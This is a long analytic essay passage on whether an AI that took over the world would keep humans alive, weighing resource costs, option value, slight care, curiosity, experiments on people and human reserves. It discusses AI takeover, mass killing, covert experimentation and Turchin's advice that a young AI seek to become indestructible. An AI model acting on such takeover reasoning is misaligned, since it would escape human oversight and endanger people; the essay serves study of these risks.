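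If there were many AIs, they might protect human property to protect their own. An AI that had invested in factories would want other AIs to respect its ownership, and might worry that taking human property would set a precedent for stronger AIs to take its factories. But AIs could also agree to respect one another's property and ignore ours. European settlers in America often recognised one another's deeds to land they had taken from the people who lived there. Human property would be safer if AIs held theirs under the same laws and couldn't take ours without putting their own at risk.

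## What it costs to keep people, and the value of deciding later

Even an AI that could take everything people own would have no reason to do so unless it gained something. If keeping people took few enough resources, almost any use for them would justify it. An AI that controlled the solar system might keep eight billion people just to get one surprising result from them each century.

This argument admits that people may be nearly useless to the AI, but they must still add something that the best substitutes don't.

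### What a habitat weighs

Turchin estimates how much matter an AI would need to house everyone in space habitats. He starts with the International Space Station, which he says weighs 300 tons and holds six people, or 50 tons each. The finished station actually weighs about 420 tons and usually has a crew of seven, or 60 tons each. Turchin assumes that an AI could manage with 10 tons per person, so habitats for everyone would weigh about 100 billion tons. The Earth weighs about 6 × 10²¹ tons, which he takes to be half of the easily reachable solid matter in the inner solar system. The habitats would therefore use about one part in 120 billion of that matter.

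Ten tons may be far too little, because the space station depends on regular deliveries from Earth, while a permanent settlement would have to grow its own food and make its own spare parts. But even if each person needed a thousand times as much, the share would still be about one part in 120 million.

Turchin also considers keeping much less than this, or much more.

| What the AI keeps | Rough weight | Share of the available matter |
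|---|---|---|
| Records of people | A few milligrams | Almost nothing |
| A small group on one space base | A few thousand tons | About one part in a billion billion |
| Everyone, in space habitats | 100 billion tons | About one part in 120 billion |
| The Earth as a planet | 6 × 10²¹ tons | About half |

As he points out, leaving the planet alone would require by far the largest sacrifice. An AI in a hurry to build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, would want the Earth's matter, and he thinks even a benevolent AI might be in a hurry. The Earth's strong gravity makes it harder to mine than the asteroids, and planets like it may be rare. He hopes both points would count in its favour. The small sacrifice needed to keep people alive is therefore a much better argument for keeping them alive somewhere than for leaving them on Earth.

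### A small share of a fortune

People on Earth would also need sunlight. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion. That share is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere whose radius is Earth's distance from the Sun. It equals R²/4D², where R is Earth's radius (6,400 km) and D is its distance from the Sun (150 million km).

Yudkowsky uses this figure in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, his 2024 reply to people who think superintelligences would leave us alone because the solar system is so large. Bernard Arnault, who runs the luxury goods company LVMH, had about $170 billion at the time. The same share of his fortune is $77. He could easily afford to give a stranger that much, but this is no reason to expect he will. Even if he handed out $77 at random until his money ran out, he could pay for only about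 2.2 billion of the things somebody might want.

Commenters on the essay pointed out that Arnault gives to charity. One put the total at around $100 million, more than a million times $77. But he chooses the causes, so this supports Yudkowsky's point that what matters is whether he wants to give. Another commenter objected that humanity is only asking to keep what it already has. Many people would find that easier to grant than a request for a gift, but an AI that valued only paperclips would lose the same amount of energy either way.

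If each extra unit of resources is worth less to an AI than the one before, the AI would find it easier to act on a weak reason to keep people as it grew richer. Someone with a hundred coats hardly misses one. But a paperclip maker gets as many paperclips from its last ton of steel as from its first, so growing richer wouldn't make keeping people any easier. And an AI with no reason at all to keep people would value even a nearly worthless ton of steel more than them.

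Yudkowsky adds that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive would need 800 billion watts. That is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food would take much more, but an AI that wanted to keep us alive wouldn't need a large solar system to do it.

### Delay and danger

Keeping people alive may set an AI back more through delay than through the matter and sunlight they use. An AI that expanded its industry as fast as possible might overheat the Earth or boil its oceans, so to keep people alive it would have to slow down or move them first. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that this would delay the AI by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year.

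An AI that delays loses resources because the expansion of the universe keeps moving galaxies out of reach. Greenblatt thinks the loss would probably be well under a billionth of everything the AI could eventually get. Keeping people only as uploads, digital copies of their brains that run on computers, might take about a trillionth.

An impatient AI would lose more by waiting. If it valued a result 5 per cent less for each year of delay, a month's delay would reduce that value by about 0.4 per cent, which is four million times as much as a billionth. Greenblatt notes that such an AI would also be less interested in a long struggle for power and more willing to make deals with people.

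Competition could make a short delay even more damaging to an AI. Suppose two AIs of equal size each double their factories every month. If one stops for a month to move people to safety, it will be half the size of the other. Both might therefore refuse to stop, although they could easily spare the month if they could trust each other to do the same.

Keeping people alive might also be dangerous for the AI. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that humans who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. He thinks the AI would find it easier to take people apart than to watch them all closely enough to prevent this.

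Even a very small risk from keeping people could outweigh the resources their habitats would use. If people had a one-in-a-million chance of bringing the AI down, keeping them would reduce its expected gains by a millionth. That fraction is about 120,000 times the share of matter in Turchin's estimate for the habitats.

The AI could use some of its resources to reduce the risk, though. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to Soares under the post, thinks a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity much lower than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter suggests assigning several superintelligent police to each person, which would take little energy compared with what the person's body uses. This seems right for an AI that already controls the world's industry. The danger is greater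 before then, while people can still switch it off.

Turchin tells a young AI that trying to kill everyone would provoke more resistance and make people more likely to switch it off, so it should aim to become indestructible instead. John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt in 2026, also expects people to fight back, so he doubts that they would die passively as factories spread. He thinks that either relatively few people would die or all of them would. An AI that had to defeat people before it could expand would already have spent much of the effort needed to kill them, and might see little reason to stop.

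### Waiting before an irreversible choice

An AI that sees no use for people today might find one later, and if it has destroyed them, it may be unable to bring them back. The economists Arrow and Fisher studied the same problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), where they considered whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be in its natural state. Building on the land can't be undone, but an owner who waits can still build next year.

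Waiting has an extra value because the owner can learn more before choosing. Arrow and Fisher called this form of option value quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. It exists only when there is uncertainty, an action that can't be undone, and a chance to learn.

Suppose an AI would gain 1 unit of value now by destroying people, and there is a chance q that they will later prove to be worth 1,000 units. If the AI keeps them and permanently gives up the gain, its expected value is 1,000 × q, which is more than 1 if q exceeds 0.001. So it should keep people even if it is 99.8 per cent sure that they are useless.

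The AI doesn't have to give up the gain for good, because it can wait until it learns the answer and destroy people then if they turn out to be useless. Suppose the delay reduces the gain from 1 to 0.99. If q is 0.0005, destroying people is the better choice under the first calculation, since 1,000 × 0.0005 is only 0.5. But waiting and then choosing is worth 0.5 + 0.9995 × 0.99, or about 1.49. That is 0.49 more than destroying people now, and the difference comes entirely from being able to act on what the AI learns. With these figures, waiting is better than destroying them now whenever q is above about one in 100,000.

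Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. If an owner could get it only by building on part of the land, they would learn nothing by waiting. An AI might be in the opposite position, because it could learn some things about people's usefulness only by keeping them alive. This would strengthen the case for keeping a few people, but perhaps not many.

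### An open letter to a superintelligence

In 2023 James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller published an open letter to a future superintelligence, asking it to spare humanity. They hoped the AI would come across the letter before it had the power to destroy us, and for most of the letter they assumed the AI would neither love nor hate people.

Their first argument is option value. An AI that plans to turn planets into computers should expect to know far more later than it does now, and some of what it learns might give it a reason to want people. It could perhaps bring us back after killing us, but that might take more resources than keeping us alive, and we would be less inclined to trust it. If it is determined to kill everyone, they ask it to at least make sure first that it could reverse the decision.

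They also suggest that the AI might not fully understand its own goals. If training had given it a goal it had not yet recognised, killing people might turn out to be a mistake by its own standards. They propose a trial period of a few centuries, during which people would look for ways to be worth keeping and build machines to help with the search. They say the AI would lose almost nothing by waiting.

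The proposal would be attractive if the AI needed centuries to find the answer. One reader, writing as an AI with an arbitrary goal, said it would probably keep people in some form while it was unsure, because doing so would take few resources. But working out the best strategy would be its first priority, so its uncertainty would not protect people for long.

The chance of finding a use for people would fall as the search went on, even if no final answer arrived. If it started at one in a hundred and halved with every century without success, it would be one in 1,600 after four centuries, below the one-in-a-thousand threshold from the simpler calculation. If the threshold were lower, the chance would still fall below it, but later.

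However, an AI can't settle some questions by thinking. It might meet aliens in ten million years, for example, and people might be useful in dealing with them, but it could only find out by waiting. That would be a lasting reason to keep the option of having people, though not necessarily to keep any alive in the meantime.

### Cheaper ways to keep the choice open

Turchin recommends that an AI that has to kill humanity do so reversibly, by freezing people's brains or at least scanning them, so that it could reconstruct the people later. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay about life under superintelligent AI, describes a plan that would take even fewer resources. The AI would keep only genetic data and internet archives, and it would restart humanity by growing new people in a society of AIs pretending to be human.

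Suppose again that the AI gains 1 by destroying people, and that they have a 0.002 chance of proving to be worth 1,000. Keeping them for good then has an expected value of 2. If keeping an archive reduces the AI's gain by 0.01 and would let it recover 95 per cent of their value, destroying people and keeping the archive is worth 1 + 1.9 − 0.01 = 2.89. This is more than the value of keeping people, even though the archive is an imperfect copy.

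If an AI could scan brains well enough to rebuild people, or raise children from stored DNA, killing people would no longer be irreversible for the AI. It would still be the end for those it killed, unless a copy made from a scan would really be the same person. A young AI may not have this technology, and until it does, it can't reliably replace living people. Option value probably protects people best during this period, but it also gives the AI a reason to develop the technology.

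An AI that keeps people also risks a loss it can't reverse, because they might build a rival superintelligence. Turchin argues that the choice is lopsided, because an AI that spares people can still kill them later but can't undo killing them. This holds only if the AI stays in control. If there is a chance r that people will cause the AI a loss of 1,000, keeping them permanently is worth 1,000 × (q − r), and it is worthwhile only if q exceeds r by more than 0.001.

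He replies that the AI could make the risk from people as small as it liked. If so, this objection would fail, though people might have to be guarded very closely. But when the chance that people cause harm and the chance that they prove useful are both tiny, the AI would be comparing two guesses, as with his suggestion that human observers might hold the universe together. An estimate of one in a thousand needs some evidence, because there is no limit to the number of things that might one day prove useful, and an AI that preserved them all would have little left to use.

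### Whether a little care would be enough

The small amount of resources needed to save people gives more reason for hope if the AI cares about them at all, perhaps because it learned from human writing. If saving everyone takes only a billionth of its resources, very slight care might seem enough.

Soares's post is about an AI that doesn't care about people. He argues that burning plants and animals for energy would help it build faster. It could use this energy as well as the Sun's, as long as collecting it took less energy than it yielded. Even if the AI left living things alone, the Earth would freeze if it enclosed the Sun. He agrees that an AI that enjoyed having people around would spare them, but he thinks that making an AI care even slightly in the right way, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment.

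Christiano thinks this leaves out the main question. He guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people, so even a very weak preference for or against people would matter more than the resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more than that on preserving the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in. He also expects an AI's preferences to be messy, and doubts anyone can be confident that it wouldn't care about people at all.

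He still gave about a 50 per cent chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths. AIs at war with one another might need to grow quickly or seize what people have. Weak AIs might kill many people to make others give in. An AI might also dislike people, or want the Earth in particular for a giant data centre. He thought each of these more likely than death from indifference.

Soares answered that he didn't expect long wars, because one AI would probably win quickly. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but expected it to build an improved imitation of us. He suggested that people who preserve nature might also change it to stop wild animals from suffering. He and Yudkowsky add, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* on their book's website, that an AI that behaves kindly 95 per cent of the time is not necessarily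 95 per cent kind, and may not give humanity any useful share of its resources.

An AI that cared slightly about people might set aside a small share of its resources for them, however rich it became. Or it might value each life at a fixed amount, and sacrifice people whenever something else was worth more. A reader of Greenblatt's notes illustrates the second with an AI that counts each death as a loss of 1 and each star it uses for itself as a gain of 1,000. The reader thinks this AI would accept a slower expansion to avoid killing eight billion people, but would give them only what they needed to live.

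That may be too hopeful. This AI would give up at most eight million stars to save everyone. According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, about four billion galaxies are within reach. If each has 100 billion stars, a billionth of the total is 400 billion stars and a trillionth is 400 million. Even the smaller number is fifty times the AI's limit. Although it cares about every person alive, it would let them all die unless it could save them with much less delay. An AI that set aside a millionth of its resources, as Turchin asks, would have more than enough to save them.

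The size of the universe is therefore bad for people if the AI's care is of the second kind, because the more the AI stands to gain from hurrying, the less a fixed number of lives counts in comparison.

Greenblatt accepts that slight care might fail for several reasons, including impatience, competition and neglect. A construction company willing to spend a penny to save a rare beetle might still never check for any on the site. Human organisations are bad at carrying out tiny aims unrelated to their main work, though he thinks a very capable AI would probably do better.

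He puts the chance that an AI would be at least slightly motivated to keep people alive at about 85 per cent, and the chance that this motivation would not be enough at about 20 per cent. That gives roughly a 70 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68) that slight care exists and is enough to prevent mass death from industrial growth. After adding other dangers, such as killing during the takeover itself, he estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, there is about a 25 per cent chance of extinction, and about half of all people would die on average.

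He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. The reader who used the example of the stars gives at most a 15 per cent chance that the AI would care even a little. Replacing 85 per cent with 15 in the same calculation lowers the result from 68 to 12 per cent. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the AI would care, and very little about the resources needed to keep people.

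### Survival without control

Someone who accepts the slight-care argument can still expect people to lose nearly everything else. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that if AI development continues on its present course, humanity will probably survive, but with only a tiny share of the universe and no way to get more. The essay compares an AI that cares about us at least a little to people who discover a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most of us wouldn't let the octopuses die out if saving them were safe and took almost no resources.

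Even a tiny share of an AI's resources could be large by human standards. Turchin calculates that if an AI ran a whole galaxy, a millionth of its resources would be about 100,000 stars. The essay's author expects that a superintelligence would make very good use of whatever people received. But the people living when AI takes over might not benefit. Expanding from the Earth immediately could be so valuable that the AI would digitise everyone and rebuild them later, or restart humanity from records after the present population had died.

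One commenter objects that this outcome depends on a delicate balance, because people would die out if AIs valued them slightly less and would get a real share of power if AIs valued them slightly more. The range between may be wider than this suggests. If keeping people alive takes a billionth of the AIs' resources, and people would need about 1 per cent to have any real influence, the share they receive could vary by a factor of ten million without people dying out or gaining that influence.

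## Curiosity, history and the conditions in which people would be kept

If an AI kept people alive on a small share of its resources, how well they lived would depend on why it kept them. Elon Musk hopes it will keep them out of curiosity. He founded xAI in 2023 to build an AI that tries to understand the universe, and he has argued ever since that such an AI would want humanity to continue.

### More interesting than rocks

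In a July 2023 talk, Elon Musk said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", and that humanity is probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system put together (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*).

In February 2026 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a better argument. If an AI destroyed humanity, it could use the material to build a few more robots, but these would add little to the enormous number it already had, and it would lose everything it could have learned from watching people develop.

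Patel replied that the robots needn't be identical, since the AI could make a million different kinds, or turn people into something more interesting. Zvi Mowshowitz makes much the same point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, arguing that an AI that wants variety can make other AIs that differ from one another. Musk compares people with rocks and with copies of one robot, but an AI would compare them with the most interesting thing it could make from the same matter.

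Patel also doubted that seeking the truth makes anyone kind, since physicists made discoveries in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. Musk answered that scientists who can't escape a system will work within it without necessarily believing in it. That may be true of some of them, but German scientists still built the rockets that hit London. An AI could be just as good at physics and still do people a great deal of harm.

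Musk told Patel that these were only probabilities, and RTVI's *А как быть с дефицитом ресурсов?* reports that he told The Economist in July that the risk from AI was still not zero. In an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast in October, he discussed a world where people were no longer in charge and joked, "I hope AI is nice to us", according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’*. Being curious about people would not necessarily lead an AI to treat them well.

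### What curiosity does to fruit flies

In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander sympathises with Musk's reluctance to program one culture's morality into an AI. But he thinks that nobody yet knows how to build a maximally curious AI, and that people wouldn't be safe with one.

Alexander observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies rarely benefit. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness. It might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer for comparison, or keep everyone in tanks and prod them. Researchers have occasionally created colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, then returned to less pleasant experiments. Alexander predicts that the AI would scan everybody, destroy the originals, learn what it could from simulations, and then take the Earth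 apart to build a particle accelerator.

The AI might also be curious about the wrong things. Alexander imagines that if fingerprints turned out to be the most complex and unpredictable part of us, and our food culture was simple by comparison, the AI would grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed people sludge.

His doubts about building such an AI come from the way training works. Developers can reward behaviour that looks curious, but many different goals would produce that behaviour. Suppose an AI makes 2,000 predictions a day, half about people and half about rocks, and gets 600 right about people and 990 right about rocks. Its goal might be to get as many right as possible, or to get the highest possible proportion right. With either goal it would study people during training, because its predictions about them have the most room to improve, so its developers couldn't tell which goal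 it had.

The difference would appear once the AI was able to remove humanity. Removing us would reduce the total from 1,590 to 990, so an AI that wanted the highest number would leave us alone. But it would also raise the proportion from 79.5 to 99 per cent, which would give an AI that wanted the highest proportion a reason to do it.

Alexander similarly imagines an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system and would be most certain of the answer if the solar system were empty. Another AI might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would complicate matters. Musk wants an AI to ask where humanity will go, and thezvi remarks that this question is easiest to answer if humanity goes "nowhere".

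Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Its owner could tell it to be curious, and tell it to stop if it started dissecting people. An AI whose deepest goal was curiosity would have no reason to obey that order.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would have anything like curiosity. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they point out that chess programs win without feeling any drive to win, and they expect a superintelligence to investigate the world without being fascinated by it. The AI with two dams to build, for example, tested design A only because the result would help with the second dam. Such an AI would stop studying people once the answers stopped being useful.

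### Human history as a clue to aliens

An AI might have a practical reason to study people. When Sotala asked for arguments in 2012, one reader replied that many superintelligences would preserve and simulate their history to help predict what kinds of aliens they might meet. The reader thought this would apply even to an AI that wanted only gold atoms, though not to every AI. This argument avoids one weakness of Musk's claim, because it doesn't require the AI to find people interesting for their own sake.

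Others in the discussion asked why human history would be the best evidence. An AI could study other AIs, which might resemble the aliens more closely than we do. History has happened only once, but an AI could test its theories by designing new forms of life or raising some humans in different circumstances.

Having only one case is a serious limitation. Suppose civilisations differ in how aggressive they are, with a standard deviation of 10 points on some scale, and the AI uses humanity's aggression to predict that of the next civilisation it meets. Humanity may be unusual, the other civilisation may be unusual, and the AI may have mismeasured human aggression by about 2 points because its records are incomplete. Its typical error is then √(10² + 10² + 2²), or 14.3 points. Perfect knowledge of humanity would reduce this only to √(10² + 10²), or 14.1, and would not show how typical humanity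 is.

The reader who proposed the argument thought that people might remain informative for billions of years, because aliens could be deadly and the AI could keep finding clues about them in human history. Another reader thought that one generation would be more than enough data. In either case, the AI would be interested in how humans evolved and came to build machines, which would already have happened. It could study those events through archives, fossils and DNA, and perhaps through a few decades of interviews with people who remembered the machines' early years. People born later would know about those years only from the same records.

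Living people would be awkward historical exhibits because they change. An AI that kept them to show what its makers were like would have a reason to stop their descendants from changing their language or inventing new tools.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe how an AI's records might lead to people living again. In their scenario, the AI sends probes to other stars, meets aliens and sells them a copy of its record of the Earth. The aliens then run digital copies of us for their own purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the most plausible story they know in which humanity goes on living after AI takes over, and they don't consider it a happy one.

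### How many people, and for how long

Whether an AI watched people out of curiosity, to prepare for aliens or to learn from their mistakes, it would have to decide how many to keep. For many questions about individuals, a sample of ten thousand would be nearly as good as eight billion. Studying societies would take more people. If about half of all societies with a certain constitution collapse, an AI could estimate that proportion by watching a hundred of them, with a typical error of five percentage points. With ten thousand people in each, this would take a million people, or one in eight thousand of those now alive.

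But a town of ten thousand can't have a stock exchange, a film industry or a world war. To understand those, an AI might need hundreds of millions of people, and several populations of that size if it wanted to compare them. This is probably the best reason to keep billions of people, though it depends on the AI being interested in large human societies in particular.

The AI's interest in people would also fade. If it estimates something about them by averaging one independent observation a year, its typical error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of years. After a century, another year reduces the error by about 0.5 per cent. After ten thousand years, another year reduces it by only about 0.005 per cent. People would still need as much food as before, so at some point the AI would learn too little from them to justify feeding them.

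Musk could reply that people keep changing, so there is always something new to see. He told Patel that if we live in a simulation, whoever runs it will probably switch it off when it gets boring. 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of the interview with Isaacson, includes a similar suggestion that stagnant civilisations are the first to disappear. If an AI thought this way, it would be dangerous for people to settle their quarrels and be content. The AI might start a war among them to create novelty, or decide that they were no longer worth keeping.

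### Watching and experimenting

An AI interested in ordinary human mistakes has a reason to leave people some freedom. But if it wants to know why people act as they do, it may learn more by interfering.

Suppose there are a hundred villages, half of them peaceful and half quarrelsome. Feuds break out in 10 per cent of the peaceful villages and 50 per cent of the quarrelsome ones. Forty of the peaceful villages and 10 of the quarrelsome ones hold a weekly assembly, which has no effect on feuds. An AI that only watched would see feuds in 18 per cent of the villages with assemblies and 42 per cent of those without, and might conclude that assemblies prevent feuds.

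To find out, it could choose fifty villages at random, make them hold assemblies, and forbid assemblies in the other fifty. The rate of feuds would then be about 30 per cent in both groups. The experiment would teach the AI something it might never have learned by watching, but it would take away the villagers' right to decide whether to meet.

People who knew about the experiment might behave differently, so the AI would do better to hide it. The villagers could go on believing that the assembly had been their own idea. An AI that wanted to know how its experiments changed people would also need to leave some people undisturbed for comparison. Those people would have real freedom, but they wouldn't have chosen their group.

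Musk has since suggested a more direct way to protect freedom. In an interview with Tablet magazine, translated in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he proposed that an AI's goal could be to maximise the overall freedom of action of all humanity. An AI with that goal would have a reason to leave people free even if it learned nothing from them. But the AI's concern for people, rather than its curiosity, would then be protecting them, and its builders would have to know how to give it that concern.

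### Hens and patients

People who are free can still be miserable, and an AI that kept people for what it could learn from them would have limited reason to make them happy. The comparison with egg farming on the If Anyone Builds It website covers breeding as well as living conditions. Farmers have bred hens to lay faster, and some chickens now grow such large breasts that they can't walk. Even cattle farmers who are closer to their animals decide which ones will mate. Several companies are trying to make beef without cows, and if they succeed, most of the cows would no longer be needed.

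An AI that wanted to observe ordinary people would have a reason not to breed them this way, because doing so would change what it was studying. An AI that valued unusual accidents might breed people for rashness, or give them bad schools so they made more errors. Someone who wants only cheap eggs has no reason to press farms to treat chickens better, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this pressure comes from people who care about chickens.

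An observer that values mistakes also gains nothing by preventing them. Suppose people are testing a new medicine that an AI thinks is equally likely to cure them or damage their hearts. The AI could learn a lot from the trial, so it has a reason to let it continue. If the AI were already certain the medicine was harmful, it would learn little from more deaths but still gain nothing by warning anyone.

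Human researchers have let people come to harm in order to study them. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began observing about 400 Black men with syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the disease developed without treatment. Penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s, but the researchers withheld it so they could keep observing the men. The study ended in 1972, after a former employee took the story to a journalist and the public was outraged. The researchers' interest in the men kept the study going for forty years but did not protect them.

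An AI would have some reason to look after the people it studied. A zoologist learns little about life in the wild from caged animals that pace all day, and an AI studying a starving population would mostly learn about starvation. If it wanted to see normal human behaviour, it would want most of its subjects to live about as well as they would have without the AI. But people living without help have often endured plagues, slavery and the deaths of many of their children.

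### A human reserve

Many people might still rather run their own lives, with the usual dangers, than be part of an experiment. An AI could let them do so in something like a nature reserve.

Musk told Isaacson that a superintelligence might have no interest in ruling us, just as people don't manage the daily lives of chimpanzees. In the translation from 虎嗅网, the chimpanzees live in a reserve, while HK01's *馬斯克料超級AI難受控 智慧達人類百萬倍 如黑猩猩難指揮人類* places them in a forest. The difference matters because someone has to decide to protect a forest before it becomes a reserve.

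In a human reserve, people could marry, farm, start religions and govern themselves while the AI watched. It wouldn't rescue them from floods or bad governments, but people have no superintelligence to rescue them now either. Patel imagined a similar arrangement in which people stay on Earth while robots spread to other stars. Some people would probably accept such an arrangement gladly, especially if they expected to die otherwise.

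The arrangement could also be fairly stable. An AI that wanted to know how people behave when left alone would spoil its evidence by interfering, so it would have a reason not to interfere even if it weren't kind. It would still have to set some limits, such as stopping the residents from building a rival superintelligence, but it could do this by restricting a few dangerous technologies without deciding how people lived.

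The main danger is that the AI would want the land for something else. Hardly anyone wants to rule chimpanzees, but people have endangered them by clearing their forests, hunting them and spreading diseases to them. People who care about animals, or who earn money from visitors, have set aside reserves for some of them and hired guards. An AI that wanted only information would protect a human reserve until it had a better use for the land. Option value might delay its taking the land, but only while it thought there could be something left to learn.

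According to RTVI, his interviewer at The Economist reminded Musk of a different comparison he had made ten years earlier, when he said people might become like a superintelligence's pet Labradors. A Labrador has less freedom than a wild chimpanzee, but its owner takes it to the vet out of affection rather than to learn about dogs.

### Preservation without care

People might be worse off with an AI that had a lasting use for them but no concern for them than with one that killed them. Shin compares Musk's plan to the 1967 short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a computer destroys humanity but keeps five survivors alive to torture them for entertainment or revenge. An AI with neither motive could cause suffering on a much larger scale in pursuit of information.

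One reply in Sotala's discussion was that an AI simulating history to predict aliens would have no reason to give the simulated people long or pleasant lives. To get accurate results, it would have to reproduce the poor conditions of the past. Suppose it simulated the Black Death a thousand times to learn how the plague might have gone differently. The original killed at least 25 million people in Europe. If the simulated people were conscious and as many died each time, the simulations would cause at least 25 billion more plague deaths.

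Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect a superintelligence to kill us, but they can't rule out that it would occasionally run copies of people in controlled settings. They think the outcome would probably be horrible if it found something like humans the most fascinating thing possible. thezvi likewise doubts that people would have a good time if an AI redesigned them to be as interesting to it as possible.

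This kind of suffering may be unlikely, because an AI might lose interest in people within a few centuries or use much cruder simulations. Alexander mentions the citizens in the computer game SimCity, who are little more than preferences about traffic and presumably feel nothing. But the preservation argument assumes that an AI would keep needing real people because nothing simpler would do. People who accept that argument should therefore be the most worried about giving an AI a strong interest in people before its builders know how to make it care about them.
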